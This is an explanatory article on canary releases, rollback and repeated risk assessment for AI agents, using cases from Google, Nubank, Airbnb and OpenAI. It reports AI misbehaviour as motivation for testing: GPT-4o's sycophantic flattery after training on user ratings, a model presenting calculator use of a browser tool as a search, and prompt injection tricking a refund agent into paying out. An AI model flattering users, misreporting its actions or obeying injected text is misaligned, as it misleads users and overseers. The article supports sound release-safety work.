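# Canary release, rollback and repeated risk assessment when agents or tools are added to a live AI system

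## What a canary release and a rollback are, and what counts as a release of an AI agent

A canary release is a way of changing a computer system while people are using it. The operator applies the new version to a small share of the users or traffic, compares the results with those from the rest, and then widens the change or withdraws it. The name comes from coal miners, who took canaries underground because the birds, being smaller and breathing faster, were overcome by poisonous gas before the people were. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) traces the idea to the Scottish physiologist John Scott Haldane in 1913.

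*Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's *Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), defines canarying as deploying a change to part of a software service for a limited time and evaluating the result. The part that receives the change is called the canary, and the unchanged part is the control group. An operator needs a way to deploy the change to only part of the service, a way to judge whether the change is good or bad, and a release process that acts on that judgment.

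A canary release is useful even after engineers have tested a change, because test environments never quite match the real one and tests never cover every situation. Some defects will get through, and releasing the change everywhere at once would spread them everywhere. In Google's experience, new programs and new configurations trigger most incidents. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a template written around an imaginary game service, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes.

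### What a small release saves

Google gives the example of a new version of a web service with a bug that makes it fail 20% of the requests it receives. Releasing it to everyone would cause 20% of all requests to fail, while sending it only 5% of the traffic would limit the failures to 1% of all requests (20% of 5%).

How much that matters depends on how much the service is allowed to fail, which engineers call its error budget. The budget equals 1 minus the service's reliability target. In Thurgood's example, a service with a 99.9% target that receives a million requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them. When the service has used up its budget, the team halts all changes and releases, apart from security fixes and the most urgent repairs, until the service is back within its target.

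A million requests in four weeks is about 1,490 an hour, if traffic is even. If the buggy version serves everyone, about 300 requests fail each hour and the month's budget is gone in under three and a half hours. If it serves only 5% of traffic, about 15 fail each hour and the budget lasts 67 hours, which gives the engineers nearly three days to notice the bug.

A small release can make a fault harder to notice, because an overall error rate of 1% can look like ordinary noise. The fault becomes obvious only if the monitoring separates the canary from the rest of the system, showing an error rate of 20% in the canary and almost zero elsewhere. Google also warns that if a canary runs for 30 minutes but is judged on errors per hour, the count will include errors that happened before it started.

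Google automated the comparison years ago. Davidovič and Beyer describe an internal service that evaluated hundreds of thousands of production changes a day, including changes to configuration and data as well as programs. It passed or failed each change based only on whether the canary was meaningfully worse than the control. Because the service learned what normal behaviour looked like from past releases, an engineer who kept retrying a dangerous change could eventually train it to pass that change.

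The 20% and 5% calculation covers only failed requests. Google acknowledges in a footnote that it leaves out incidents such as data leaks, where sending less traffic to the new version does not necessarily reduce the harm. The calculation also does not help with failures so rare that they never occur during a small canary.

### Going forward, going back, and some alternatives

Operators usually expand a release from 5% to everyone through a staged rollout, in which they release to larger and larger groups and decide at each step whether to continue, stop or withdraw. Google recommends judging the first, small stage on obvious signals such as crashes and failed requests, because operators do not yet know how the release behaves. They can leave subtler measures for the larger stages, which supply more data.

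Rollback means returning the system to an earlier version that was known to work. Without it, engineers have to find the bug, fix it and release the fix while the outage continues. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud division, tells teams to designate a known-good version in advance rather than default to the last one, which may have been released only an hour earlier and not yet been shown to work reliably. Teams should also be able to restore the known-good version in under five minutes and rehearse this every quarter.

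Blue/green deployment makes rolling back very easy. The operator keeps two complete copies of the system, one serving users and one on standby, puts the new release on the standby copy and switches the traffic to it. To roll back, the operator switches the traffic back. Running two copies takes twice the resources. In its basic form, the method also gives all users the change at once, which leaves no control group, but the operator can instead move the traffic gradually, which makes it an ordinary canary release.

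In a shadow run, the new version receives copies of real requests, but users see only the old version's answers. The operator discards the new answers or compares them with the old ones. Google calls this traffic teeing and warns that it works less well when the two versions share stored data, because one can distort the other's results. Google also warns that artificial test traffic on a billing system might start charging real customers' credit cards. Discarding an AI agent's answer does not cancel a payment it has made, so a shadow copy with a working payment tool could also charge real customers.

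### Four rules

Four pieces of Google's advice matter especially for AI systems, whose operators find them hard to follow.

**It is better to run one canary at a time.** When several run at once, engineers struggle to keep track of which users have which version, and the canaries distort each other's results. If complaints rise among users who received two changes, either change or the combination could be the cause. Running one at a time slows releases, so a team that releases twenty times a day has to keep each canary very short.

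A team that gives everyone the change can only compare this week with last week, which is unreliable because much else differs between weeks. In Google's example, a Monday release means comparing a working day with a weekend. Any drop in quality might have happened without the change, and the team has no unchanged group to compare with.

**A canary should run for at least as long as one unit of work takes.** This is rarely a concern for websites, where an ordinary request takes seconds. Google wrote the rule for slower jobs such as video encoding, and an AI agent's tasks are often closer to those than to web requests. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) explains that agents may be anywhere in a task when an update arrives, so the company keeps the old and new versions running side by side and moves traffic across gradually. If an agent's tasks take a day, a half-hour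 canary tests only the tasks that finish within half an hour, which are probably the easy ones.

**The canary and the control can affect each other.** The two groups usually share databases, networks and other infrastructure. They can also interact through the user. For example, a program sends a request to the canary, the answer changes what the program asks next, and the second request goes to the control. A bad canary can therefore make the control worse too, and comparing the two groups then won't reveal the problem. Google's remedy is to check both against a fixed standard as well as against each other.

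### What a release of an agent contains

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and acts by calling tools. Anthropic describes agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is a function or outside service that the agent can call, such as a search engine, a database, a browser or an email sender. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard under which each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the inputs it accepts. The model uses the description to decide when to call the tool. The tools an MCP server offers may change over time, and the protocol recommends but does not require that servers announce these changes to clients that have subscribed to them.

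An agent release is the model, prompts, tools, permissions and settings that run together, recorded under one version number. Anthropic's *Define your agent*, the documentation for its hosted agents, describes a configuration that bundles a model, a system prompt (the standing instructions), tools, MCP servers and packages of specialist know-how. When the developer adds "Always write tests" to the example agent's one-sentence prompt, the platform creates a new version. The record also includes the permission policy for the agent's tools, which by default always allows the agent to use them.

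This system is good but has two gaps. A developer can override the model, prompt or tools for a single session without changing the agent, so two sessions of the same version may run differently. A record that names an outside server does not fix the wording of that server's tool descriptions, so someone else may rewrite them later.

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, counts more kinds of change, including changes to the agent's persistent memory and to the logic that coordinates its steps. He notes that an agent's behaviour can change while its model stays the same. He also suggests limiting a canary in ways that make little sense for a website: by which tools are on, how many calls the agent may make, or which data it may access. That seems right, since 5% of traffic is a poor measure of exposure when the agent can move money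 in one conversation but not in another. Lonkar has not tried the framework on a real agent.

Measurements suggest that even changes to text warrant canary releases and rollback plans. In an experiment in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B could choose between two identical tools. When one tool's description included an added sentence claiming that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and should be called whenever possible, both models used it more than seven times as often as the other. Anthropic found that after an agent rewrote a flawed tool description, later agents finished their tasks in 40% less time.

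Prompts also change a lot. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) compares twelve dated versions of the system prompt that Anthropic publishes for its Claude Sonnet models, and finds that each new version added or removed 1,319 words on average. Yet AWS says it is a common mistake to treat prompt changes as low-risk because they involve no code. LinkedIn puts new prompts and search settings for its support agent through offline checks and a staged rollout, according to *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026).

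A provider can change an agent by updating the model behind it, even when the operator has changed nothing. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that such an update may shift the application's behaviour without notice, and that the fault may stay hidden until users complain. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers publish release notes but rarely disclose what got worse, so the operator has to work that out. It is sensible to keep the model version fixed where the provider allows it and to count every model update as a new release of the agent.

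### A support agent gains a refund tool

For example, an online shop might have a support agent that can look up orders and write replies. The shop's staff already use a refund function every day, and the team now connects it to the agent without writing any program code. They give the agent permission to call the function, write a description of it ("Refunds an order. Use this to resolve complaints.") and add a line about late parcels to the prompt.

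Each of these edits changes what the agent does. If the permission requires a staff member's approval, the agent proposes a refund and a person decides. If the permission always allows the call, the same conversation ends in a payment, perhaps with the same reply to the customer. The description also matters, because an agent told to "use this to resolve complaints" is more likely to refund someone who disliked the box than an agent told to "use this only when the carrier confirms a loss". Depending on its wording, the new prompt line could make refunds routine for any parcel a day late.

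The ability to make payments can also change the effect of the existing prompt, which is harder to notice because nobody has edited it. For example, the prompt may have long included an instruction to settle every complaint in a single conversation. That was harmless while the agent could only write replies, but now the quickest way to settle a complaint is to pay.

The shop's earlier tests would probably miss all of this. If they graded replies for accuracy and politeness, the new agent might well pass. A canary release judged by Google's preferred measures for a web service, error codes and response times, would also show no problem, because a refund the agent should not have made still goes through quickly and without an error. The shop would need to count refunds per hundred conversations and compare that rate with the rate in the control group, where its staff issue the refunds.

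The shop would also need to reassess the risk from dishonest customers. Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or message that an agent reads as data but obeys as an instruction. A customer who tried it on the old agent could get an odd reply, but on the new agent they could get money. Rolling back would stop further refunds but would not recover those already paid. For those, the shop would need a compensating action, which is one that offsets the effect of an action that cannot be undone. It could, for example, ask the customer to pay the money back.

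The shop's original risk assessment could therefore have been sound and still be of little use after that afternoon, because it concerned an agent that could not pay anyone. Re-assessment means repeating all or part of a risk assessment because the system, its tools or its use has changed. It is hard to know how much to repeat, and research so far offers limited help. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers and counted 570 contributions, of which only 54 concerned the maintenance of agents after deployment. It calls the evidence for sustained improvement across releases fragmented. Real releases, including the ones that went wrong, are therefore some of the best evidence available, and each can be examined for what the change exposed that the earlier tests had not.

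## A customer-support agent released to a few percent of users first

Customer support suits canary releases of agents because conversations are short and plentiful, many of them concern the same few problems, and a person can take over when the agent gets stuck. Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users, releases its support agents this way. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes the release path and the results for five agents.

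The main example is an agent for customers who want to know where their new card is. It has three tools, which look up the customer's profile, check the delivery and order a replacement card. Only the replacement tool changes anything outside the conversation.

### Nubank's release path

Nubank splits the text the model reads into modules and gives each its own version number. The modules are general instructions, step-by-step routines adapted from staff procedures, reply templates, tool descriptions, and a working memory of what the agent has gathered so far. A release is a combination of module versions. If the agent skips an address check, for example, the team finds the module responsible and edits only that one.

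Gupta and colleagues add that changing one step of a routine does not require re-testing the whole prompt. That seems optimistic, because the model processes all the modules together, and an edit to one can change how it follows another. In the experiments in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, well-meant additions to a prompt improved some abilities and worsened others, with effects on keeping to a strict output format and following instructions. Separate version numbers make a fault easier to trace, but the modules can still affect one another.

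Each candidate must then pass an offline evaluation. The candidate handles real or simulated conversations, other language models grade the results, and the team promotes it only if its scores match or beat the current version's. Nubank built these automated graders from examples that three analysts had labelled, and treated the majority label as correct. It had 888 examples for mistakes in reissuing cards and 816 for checks of delivery data, but only 90 for whether the agent had fully resolved the problem.

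Even after Nubank used software to improve the judges' instructions, the delivery-data judge agreed with the analysts only 73% of the time, up from 58%, and the reissue judge 82%, up from 78%. Judges like these can still compare two versions, because their mistakes partly average out over many conversations, but the mistakes also make the difference look smaller. If the 73% judge errs equally often in both directions, a true gap of 10 points between two versions will look like 4.6 points. Judges like these are much less useful for finding one dangerous reply among thousands.

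*Test Before You Deploy* points out a more general problem with offline tests, which is that engineers have no principled way to tell how much of a system's real use a set of natural-language tests covers. The pass marks in the paper's own experiments were based on intuition.

Versions that pass go to between 1% and 5% of traffic, where the team watches four measures:

- The self-service rate is the share of support needs that customers resolve without a person's help.
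- The transactional net promoter score (tNPS) comes from a survey straight after the conversation, which asks how likely the customer is to recommend the service. In its usual form, it is the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 out of 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less.
- The escalation rate is the share of conversations that the agent hands to a person.
- The error rate is the share of requests that fail for technical reasons, such as a timeout.

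The team has to read these measures together. As Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, an agent can raise its tNPS by sending every difficult or frustrated customer to a person, which lowers the self-service rate. An agent that never hands anyone over will have a high self-service rate, at least for a while. Satisfaction can also rise because of a fault, if customers like it. When the self-service rate of Nubank's product-explanation agent fell by 1.5 points, the cause was failed requests to the language model. Without a measure of technical errors, the team could have mistaken these failures for bad answers.

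All four measures could miss a replacement card that the agent should not have ordered, because the customer may still be happy with the conversation. Nubank would also need to count reissued cards per hundred conversations, just as the online shop in the earlier example would need to count refunds.

Gupta and colleagues cover the gradual rollout in a single sentence and give no threshold for stopping it. Lonkar wants every canary to have an explicit stop condition and someone with explicit authority to stop it. He also wants a record of both versions, the start and end times, the amount of exposure, the measurements, any alerts and the reason for any rollback. He forbids the candidate to change itself during the canary, because users would then no longer be meeting the agent that passed the offline tests. This rule matters for any agent that keeps notes from one conversation to the next,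 because it may behave differently by the end of the week than it did on Monday.

Handing the conversation to a person limits the damage from a bad version. Nubank's agent does this when the situation falls outside its routines, when it cannot retrieve the data it needs, or when it has low confidence in its reply. This works well when the agent is stuck, but it doesn't help in the more worrying case where the agent gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

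Nubank treats a new model as a change to the prompt and runs the full evaluation before any switch. When it moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the prompt needed one new instruction. GPT-4.1 had looked up the customer's data before replying even though the prompt didn't require it, but GPT-5 did so only when told to. With the instruction added, the GPT-5 agent failed less often than the GPT-4.1 agent on every test except conciseness, and it did better with real customers. Without the offline tests, Nubank might have concluded that the newer model was worse.

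### What Nubank's results are worth

Nubank A/B tested ten variants of the card-delivery agent, giving different groups of users different versions at the same time. (Gupta and colleagues elsewhere count eleven, presumably including the baseline.) It launched each variant at 1% of traffic and then increased the share. The baseline could only search help articles or transfer the customer to a person. Later variants gained a structured routine, tools for looking up deliveries and customers, detection of frustrated customers, the ability to reissue a card without staff, and rules to curb wordy replies and misuse of tools.

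The agent's tNPS rose by 37 points, to 10 points below that of expert staff, and the self-service rate rose by 29 points. The tNPS of the other four agents also rose, by between 4.5 points (credit limits) and 40 points (debt management), though the debt agent remained 23.6 points behind the staff.

It is hard to tell how much the release process contributed to this. The card-delivery baseline could not look up a delivery, so almost any competent agent with a tracking tool would have beaten it. Gupta and colleagues also give no sample sizes or margins of error for the online results. Their account of the experiments includes no version that passed the offline tests and then failed at 1%, which would be the best evidence that the canary caught problems the offline tests missed.

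The evidence for the offline gate is better. The two versions with the largest offline improvements, with failure rates 20 to 25 points below the baseline's, also had the largest gains in tNPS. Another version barely improved offline and gained almost nothing in tNPS. This is a correlation across about ten versions of one agent, but it suggests that the automated judges measure something customers care about. The correlation concerns average quality, though, and a version with excellent averages can still have a rare, serious fault.

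The variant that could reissue cards seems to have gone through the same release process as variants that only changed the wording. This is convenient for the team but an odd way to manage risk, because a wordier agent gives the 1% of customers in a canary longer replies, while an agent with a new tool can make a kind of mistake that the old agent could not.

### Airbnb's rollout

Airbnb used more stages when it replaced a support assistant that handles millions of conversations a month, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*. In the old system, one model decided what to do and wrote the reply. In the new one, a large model chooses the tools, the actions to offer and whether to involve a person, and a smaller model then writes the reply. The actions include cancellations and refunds, so mistakes can be costly.

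Airbnb began with a shadow run in which both systems processed the same requests, so any difference in the results could not be due to one system getting easier customers. On about 1,000 turns of conversation, the old system referred to non-existent actions 2.14% of the time and the new one never did. However, the new system scored lower on style (68.5 against 76.2) and was more repetitive.

Airbnb had fixed limits for launch. At least 90% of replies had to be correct, at most 1% could be bad, and 90% had to arrive within ten seconds. The false-positive proportion for suggested actions could be at most 7%. One version of the prompt found 77.4% of the right actions, but its false-positive proportion was 8.0%, so Airbnb used another version that found 70.5% and had a false-positive proportion of 5.5%. The rejected version scored slightly higher on the usual combined measure, and without a fixed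 limit Airbnb could easily have chosen it.

People also reviewed 1,173 of the new system's conversations. One development version passed the checks for correctness and for support from the evidence but failed an internal risk check, so Airbnb did not widen its release. Nubank's account doesn't include a case like this, where a separate check stopped a version with good average scores.

Airbnb then ran a small canary and kept the old system ready to take over immediately. It assigned each user, rather than each conversation, to one version, which reduces the chance that one version's replies will influence what a customer later asks the other. At the 5% stage, 1,328 users were on the old system and 1,346 were on the new one. Replies that routed a customer to a person after a request fell from 5.60% to 3.08%, and replies that offered to connect the customer to a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49%.

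Those figures could be a bad sign if the new system were preventing customers from reaching a human agent. Airbnb therefore also checked how many customers reached one, and that rate hardly changed (8.56% against 8.20%). Nubank's four measures would benefit from a similar check.

The wider release went region by region and language by language. This is sensible because a test can seem large enough overall but have little data on a particular group. In a later week of the experiment, nearly 18,000 turns were available for comparing escalation, but only 333 were in French, too few to tell whether the new system reduced requests to speak to a person. German, Italian, Japanese and several other languages stayed on an older bot, so the experiment provides no evidence about them.

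Airbnb logs each component separately, so its operators can roll back the model that writes replies without rolling back the one that chooses actions. Doing so could create an untested combination of old and new parts. To reduce this risk, Airbnb specifies exactly what information passes between the two models and rejects anything that breaks the rules. When a tool's specification changes, the company updates the prompt and the checking software together and tests them in a shadow run before releasing them to users.

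### How many conversations a canary needs

Suppose that an agent resolves 80% of conversations and a new version resolves only 77%. To compare two groups of equal size, engineers can estimate the number of conversations each group needs with a standard formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two resolution rates. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of declaring a difference between two equally good versions. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance, and equals 0.16 + 0.1771 = 0.3371. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.3371 ÷ 0.0009, or about 2,940 conversations per group.

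The sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a small fall takes many conversations. A fall from 80% to 79% needs about 25,600 per group. A larger control group reduces the number needed in the canary somewhat. If 5% of traffic goes to the canary and the other 95% is the control, the canary needs only about 1,620 conversations to detect the three-point fall.

Detecting a change in survey scores takes more conversations. If half the respondents are enthusiastic and a fifth are unhappy, a similar calculation gives about 10,600 responses per group to detect a three-point fall in tNPS. If one customer in ten answers the survey, each group needs about 106,000 conversations.

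At the 5% stage, Airbnb's test had too few users to measure the benefit precisely. The share of customers who solved their problem without help appeared to rise by 5.1 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 12. Zhao and colleagues treated this result as a hint. With about 139,000 sessions per group, the gain was roughly 1.8 points and clearly significant. The early figure counts users and the later one counts sessions, so the comparison is rough, but relying on the early figure would probably have meant overestimating the benefit almost threefold.

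*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* advises teams to give a new prompt 5–10% of traffic and watch it for 24 to 48 hours. Whether that is enough depends on how much traffic the service gets. At 5% for 48 hours, a service needs about 16,000 conversations a day to detect the three-point fall. A service with 2,000 a day would send only 200 conversations to the new prompt in that time, and the smallest fall it could reliably detect would be roughly from 80% to 71%.

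Rare failures call for a different calculation. If a failure occurs in a fraction p of conversations, one conversation avoids it with probability 1 − p, and n independent conversations all avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs with probability p per conversation, the number of conversations n must satisfy (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p). For a 1-in-10,000 failure this is 29,956 conversations. At 1,000 a day the canary would have to run for 30 days. Even a service with three million conversations a month would need this long if it sent 1% of them to the canary.

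| What the canary should reveal | Conversations in the canary | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution falls from 80% to 70% | 290 | 7 hours |
| Resolution falls from 80% to 77% | 2,940 | 3 days |
| Resolution falls from 80% to 79% | 25,600 | 26 days |
| At least one 1-in-1,000 failure | 3,000 | 3 days |
| At least one 1-in-10,000 failure | 30,000 | 30 days |
| A failure doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 | about 8 months |

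(The rows about resolution and doubling assume a control group of the same size and 80% power. The other two assume a 95% chance of seeing the failure.)

A small canary therefore finds common faults quickly but will probably miss rare ones. The three-day canary that catches the fall to 77% has only a 26% chance of containing a 1-in-10,000 failure. Once everyone has the new version, the service will have about ten such failures a day. That matters little if each failure is a clumsy sentence, but a lot if each is a payment to the wrong person.

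These figures are optimistic because they assume that somebody recognises the failure when it happens. If monitoring catches only half the failures, the canary needs about 60,000 conversations. If the old version sometimes fails in the same way, a single failure doesn't show that the new version is at fault, which is why the last row of the table is so discouraging.

Airbnb uses separate detectors to send safety-sensitive conversations to people, regardless of the main model's output, and staff follow up on flagged conversations afterwards. It doesn't rely on its canary for these cases. Most of the safety-sensitive categories appear in well under 0.1% of turns, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for them have wide margins of error.

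### Testing for rare failures before release

Engineers can test for rare cases instead of waiting for them to turn up. Suppose one customer in 2,000 has two cards on order to different addresses, and the agent mishandles one in five of their conversations. The failure then occurs in one conversation in 10,000, and a canary would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding it. An engineer who thought of the situation could get the same chance with 14 test conversations.

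Engineers can only write tests for situations they think of, so it helps to test on real conversations, where customers get into situations no engineer would invent. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method close to a shadow run, in which the old model's last reply is removed from past conversations, the new model writes another, and the new replies are checked for bad behaviour. In tests on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, the typical forecast of how often a behaviour would occur after release was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

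Some forecasts were much worse. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that the method predicted a model would use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search at a rate of 1.7 per 100,000. The real rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000, 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the real system, which better engineering could reduce. The method also cannot measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, so OpenAI still recommends deliberately trying to make the model fail.

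Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their next step depends on what their tools return, and letting a replayed agent use the real tools could be dangerous. When OpenAI replayed 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, it used another language model to imitate the tools. Once that model had access to the original session, the code and past tool results, an automated checker could barely tell its imitation from the real thing. The method is promising, but it needs a large store of past sessions, which won't exist for a new tool.

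Shadow runs can find faults that isolated tests miss even when the requests are ordinary. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) compared the two methods for agents with physical bodies. In each round, the shadow runs revealed on average 17 more cases of drift from the agents' policies than the isolated tests did, and 8 cases of unstable retries. The isolated tests found none of the unstable retries because these appeared only under live timing.

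Repeating the tests also matters because agents vary from one attempt to the next. In *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026) reran recorded tasks with live agents and found that, at the 95th percentile, the new sessions took in up to 4.98 times as much text as the originals. Two runs of an unchanged agent can therefore look like runs of different agents, and an engineer who runs each test once may mistake chance variation for an effect of the new version.

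Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get more information from each test. They estimate how often each query would produce the bad behaviour if asked repeatedly, instead of recording only whether it did so once. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), the earlier formula with a different risk for each query. The highest risks grow fairly regularly as the number of queries increases, so the ten riskiest queries in a small test can support a forecast for a much larger deployment.

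In forecasts of the risk in 90,000 queries from a test of 900, 86% of those for misuse were within a factor of ten. That is impressive for a test a hundredth of the size, but a factor of ten is the difference between a 3-day canary and a 30-day one. The forecasts also depend on the test queries coming from the same mix as those after release.

### Longer canaries and shifting traffic

The other option is to run the canary for longer. Airbnb releases changes weekly, so a 30-day canary for each change would overlap with the next four releases, breaking Google's rule of running one canary at a time. The control group would also have to wait a month for any change that was an improvement.

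*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this downside for ordinary prediction models, which operators retrain as conditions change. Each retrained model served 20% of traffic and then all of it, and the old model returned if the new one did worse. When retraining counted as no worse than one wrong prediction, removing both the canary and rollback improved the overall result on 11 of 13 data streams. But the scoring treats all wrong predictions as equally bad, so a canary gets no extra credit for preventing a disaster. The result therefore gives an operator worried about irreversible payments little reason to skip the canary.

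They also point out that delayed outcomes lengthen a canary. In their default set-up, the canary's two stages take 3,700 of the 6,390 observations needed for a complete update, partly because the system has to wait to learn which predictions were right. A support agent can have the same problem, because a customer may leave satisfied with a promised delivery date and discover a week later that it was wrong.

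Engineers want to check the results before the test ends, but repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Someone who tests at the 5% significance level at five evenly spaced points will find a significant difference between two identical versions about 14% of the time. Sadeghian and colleagues suggest a sequential test, which accounts for the repeated checks.

Changes in traffic can mislead engineers even when the control group runs at the same time. Suppose two identical versions both resolve 80% of conversations in a normal week and 60% during a postal strike, with 10,000 conversations in each week. The canary gets 1% of traffic in the normal week and 20% in the strike week. If the engineers add the weeks together, the canary has resolved 61% and the control 71%, even though the versions are identical. Engineers can avoid this error by comparing the groups within each stage of the rollout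 before combining the differences.

No calculation can show how the new version handles conditions that never occurred during the canary. If it is worse at handling postal strikes and there was no strike, the canary will not detect the problem. OpenAI gives the release of a new tool as one reason future traffic may not resemble past traffic. Conversations with an agent that could not pay refunds will contain few attempts to trick it into paying one, and the people who would try may not discover the new tool until after the canary has finished.

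## The GPT-4o update that passed its small-scale test and was withdrawn

A bad change can pass a canary that includes plenty of users and runs in ordinary conditions, if the fault makes the measurements look better. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and praised them whether or not they deserved it. In one example from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

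OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's main account of the case, acknowledges that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This is worrying because many people consult the product about their personal lives.

### The checks before release

OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check:

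- **Offline evaluations** scored the model on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness.
- **Expert testing** meant that experienced model designers spent a lot of time talking to the model. OpenAI informally calls these sessions "vibe checks".
- **Safety evaluations** could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide. OpenAI also measured made-up facts and deception, mainly to track progress.
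- **An A/B test** gave the model to a small number of users. OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies, and how they used the product.

None of the release evaluations measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged it. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made their work part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times, report that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

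The safety evaluations that could block a launch were also poorly suited to catching sycophancy. When a model calls a user's bad idea brilliant, the user has no malicious intent and the reply may not break any rules.

### Why the users liked it

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says these ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it acknowledges that they can favour agreeable replies.

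OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-ups, and the A/B test then used the same kind of rating to judge the result. If the training taught the model to flatter people, the flattery would improve its test results.

The other measures did not correct this. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI tested a handful of candidates on users, who preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Daily return is a different measure from thumbs-up ratings, but users may also come back because they enjoy the flattery.

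OpenAI already had some reason to be suspicious of heavy use. In its month-long study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily, and the heaviest users had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may simply use ChatGPT more, so this doesn't show that it harmed them, but it does suggest that a rise in use is weak evidence that users are better off.

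The same thing could happen to the online shop with the refund tool. If the shop trained its agent on customers' ratings, the agent might learn to refund everyone who complained, and the canary release would show high customer satisfaction.

### How good changes can combine badly

OpenAI often tests small training changes separately and then combines them into one model. The April update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

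Suppose, for illustration, that the original reward signals score a frank reply 2 points higher than a flattering one, and that two training changes each shift the balance by 1.2 points towards flattery. With either change alone, the frank reply still scores 0.8 points higher, but with both, the flattering reply scores 0.4 points higher and training will encourage it. Tests of each change on its own would show a frank model.

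It is uncertain how much each change contributed. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of users made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis, that OpenAI gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. Retraining the model with one change left out at a time would help settle this, but neither account includes such an experiment.

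The combination also doesn't explain why OpenAI missed the fault. The company evaluated the combined model before launch, and the results of its offline tests and A/B test looked good. Testing the parts together can reveal a fault only if one of the tests measures it.

### The experts who thought it felt off

OpenAI says that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about tone and style. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal test, but the second suggests that OpenAI had a clearer warning than the testers' vague feeling.

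OpenAI launched the model because the users in the A/B test liked it, and has since called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the metrics over the experts.

The decision to release the update was more reasonable at the time than it looks now. The experts' unease was hard to measure, and experts can dislike changes that users are right to enjoy. A company that let any tester veto any release would release very little. One case also cannot show how often such hunches are correct, because the hunches that a company overrules without trouble rarely become public.

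Still, an objection can delay a release without vetoing it. The testers could have read a few hundred pairs of replies from the old and new models, without knowing which was which, and counted the sycophantic ones. That would probably have taken a few days, which seems a short delay when the alternative is giving hundreds of millions of people a model that worries the company's own experts.

### A prompt patch and a slower rollback

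OpenAI withdrew the update quickly once it recognised the problem:

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored early use and feedback |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Confirmed publicly that users had an earlier version |

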